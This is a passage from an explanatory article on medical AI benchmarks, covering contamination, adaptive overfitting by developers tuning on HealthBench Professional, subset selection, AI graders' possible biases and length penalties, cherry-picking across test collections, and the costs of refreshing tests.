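These tests may be closer to clinical work than MedQA, but most are just as easy to reuse. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to a free testing toolkit, shows how to run HealthBench with a single command. The benchmark's criteria are also public and work much like an answer key.

Part of HealthBench is already saturated. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning scored 95.7%, and its smaller version 96.5%, on the subset with criteria validated by at least two physicians. The same two models scored 67.2% and 64.1% on the full test.

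### The MedCheck audit

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked 56 medical benchmarks against MedCheck, a list of 46 criteria. They found that 49 (88%) took no steps against contamination, such as setting a cut-off date or adding a marker that tells developers to leave the files out of training data. Forty-five (80%) had no clear maintenance plan, and 35 had no public channel for reporting mistakes.

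A language model did the first scoring, and three researchers corrected it. The scores relied on public documents, so a benchmark whose makers had checked for contamination without writing about it would count as a failure. That could make the 88% somewhat too high, though probably not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

The audit barely covers reuse. None of its 46 questions is about how often developers can test their models or whether anyone records the attempts. One question covers public access to the data, which 55 of the 56 benchmarks provided. Chen and colleagues argue that the goals on their list reinforce one another, but publishing the answers makes both contamination and private testing easier.

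### Eight versions on the same 525 cases

The clearest sign that selection is starting again comes from TietAI, a small company. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report scores for eight versions of a medical system on all 525 cases of HealthBench Professional, graded by GPT-5.4. The last version scored 62.7%, 3.7 points more than ChatGPT for Clinicians.

The developers used what they learned from the test to improve the system. Most of the points an early version lost were for specialist knowledge, so they added modules for three specialties with many points to gain. They also set a target answer length based on which lengths scored best on the 525 cases. They describe these changes openly and none of this is cheating, but it is how adaptive overfitting happens. Without new cases, nobody can tell how much of the improvement would carry over.

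Luck could explain much of the lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians. Each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the best of eight equally good versions would score about 3.3 points too high if their errors were uncorrelated, or 1.8 points too high if the correlation were 0.71. Luck can't explain the whole rise from 51.5% to 62.7%, because about six points came from giving the system the full conversation instead of only the last message, which matters in 115 of the cases. Cruz and Rey-Blanco couldn't find out which method OpenAI used for its product, and acknowledge that their lead might disappear if OpenAI used only the last message.

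A small test can be misleading. One change they tried appeared to add 3.4 points on 50 cases but lowered the score by 2.5 points on all 525.

### Training on criteria and choosing subsets

Developers also use grading criteria to train models. *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes using them as rewards to improve health models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and that their feedback becomes criteria for measuring the company's models. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trains on HealthBench, but a model that developers have repeatedly judged this way is well prepared for a test that works the same way, and some of that preparation should also help real patients.

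In November 2026, PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework*, a company press release, reported a score of 85.0% on HealthBench Professional, against 69.2% for the best published rival. Picking the best of 100 equally good systems would add only about five points on a test of this size, so selection alone can't explain a gap of almost 16 points. The system may give better answers or be better at meeting the kind of criteria this benchmark uses. Medscape also has its own list of 16 criteria, which it uses to find weaknesses and to recheck answers after each change.

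Some teams use only part of a public test. OpenEvidence used 660 MedQA questions, and the developers of *TheraAgent* (2026), a treatment-planning system, selected their own subset of HealthBench. A subset can make sense for a specialised system, but the score isn't comparable with scores on the full test. Choosing the questions also gives developers another way to favour their own system.

### When the grader is a model

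With an AI grader, developers can fit the grader's preferences as well as the questions. Cruz and Rey-Blanco also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro grade all eight versions of their system, which itself runs on Gemini models. Here are the last two:

| Version | Average length (characters) | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second to last | 4,383 | 61.7% | 67.7% |
| Last | 2,789 | 62.7% | 65.9% |

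The graders gave the higher score to different versions, although both differences are small enough to be chance. Gemini scored all eight versions 3 to 10 points higher than GPT-5.4 did. It may grade more leniently, or it may give higher scores to answers from its own family of models. Both graders would have to mark another company's system as well to show which explanation is right.

The shorter answers also show how a team can gain points from a scoring rule. HealthBench Professional deducts about 2.9 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. Cutting the average answer by 1,594 characters should therefore have reduced the deduction by about 4.7 points, but GPT-5.4's score rose by only 1.1, probably because the shorter answers met fewer of the physicians' criteria.

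Reference answers can affect scores as much as the grader does. For 87 of BRIE's questions, physicians approved alternative readings of the question, each with its own reference answer. When Cahoon and colleagues marked each response against whichever answer suited it best, the share of facts found in the models' responses rose by 12 percentage points, and one system moved from tenth place to fourth. Some of that gain is real, because a question can have several good answers, but taking the highest of several marks also raises scores by luck.

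*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) provides 9,217 public scores that physicians gave to answers from clinicians and models, so anyone can test an AI grader against them. If people try many graders and keep the one that agrees best with the physicians, that agreement will be overstated too.

### Many tests instead of one

One argument for large collections of tests is that they make overfitting less rewarding. A developer who gains three undeserved points on MedQA raises a plain average of 30 tests by 0.1 points. Luck also matters less. If all 30 tests were as long as MedQA and their chance errors were unrelated, picking the best of 100 equally good models by average score would inflate the winner's score by about 0.4 points, compared with 2.1 on MedQA alone.

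This protects the average, but developers can choose which results to announce. If two equally good models compete on 30 unrelated tests, each has about a 53% chance of a statistically significant lead on at least one, at the two-sided 5% level. Its developer could announce that result and leave out the other 29.

The tests in a collection also overlap. Medmarks includes both MedQA and questions from Medbullets, one of the websites that MedQA's questions came from, so training a model on one should raise its score on the other. Eight of the 30 benchmarks come with training questions, and Warner and colleagues have packaged these so that developers can train models on them.

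An independent tester can reduce cherry-picking by running every test itself and publishing one overall result. Artificial Analysis does this with its *Healthcare & Medical Index*. The leading model on the index, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 58, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

### What each approach costs

| Approach | Helps against | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring the test | Meaningless rankings among the leaders | Companies can keep using the questions | Fewer independent scores |
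| Replacing the questions | Memorised answers and luck on the old set | Developers can tune on the new set | Physicians' time for every edition |
| Restricting the data | Exposure and private testing | Outsiders can't check the answers | Results are hard to repeat |
| Grading by physicians' criteria | Part of the gap between exams and practice | Models can learn to please the grader | Writing the criteria and paying for an AI grader |
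| Using many open tests | Luck and tuning on any one test | Companies can pick their best results | Running every test on every model |

Each edition of LiveClin costs about $53,500, including $45,000 for checking the questions. A large AI company could easily afford this, but it's a lot for an academic team to raise twice a year. The cost would be much higher if physicians wrote the questions instead of AI models. When physicians wrote questions for comparison, they needed 189 hours for every 100 case reports. At LiveClin's usual number of questions per case, they would need about 500 hours to write a new test as long as MedQA, not including checking.

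BRIE takes less work to refresh because the clinicians checked the generator only once. But they judged just 84% of its original questions clinically relevant. If that rate still holds, about 160 of the 1,000 new questions are not clinically relevant, and nobody has removed them.
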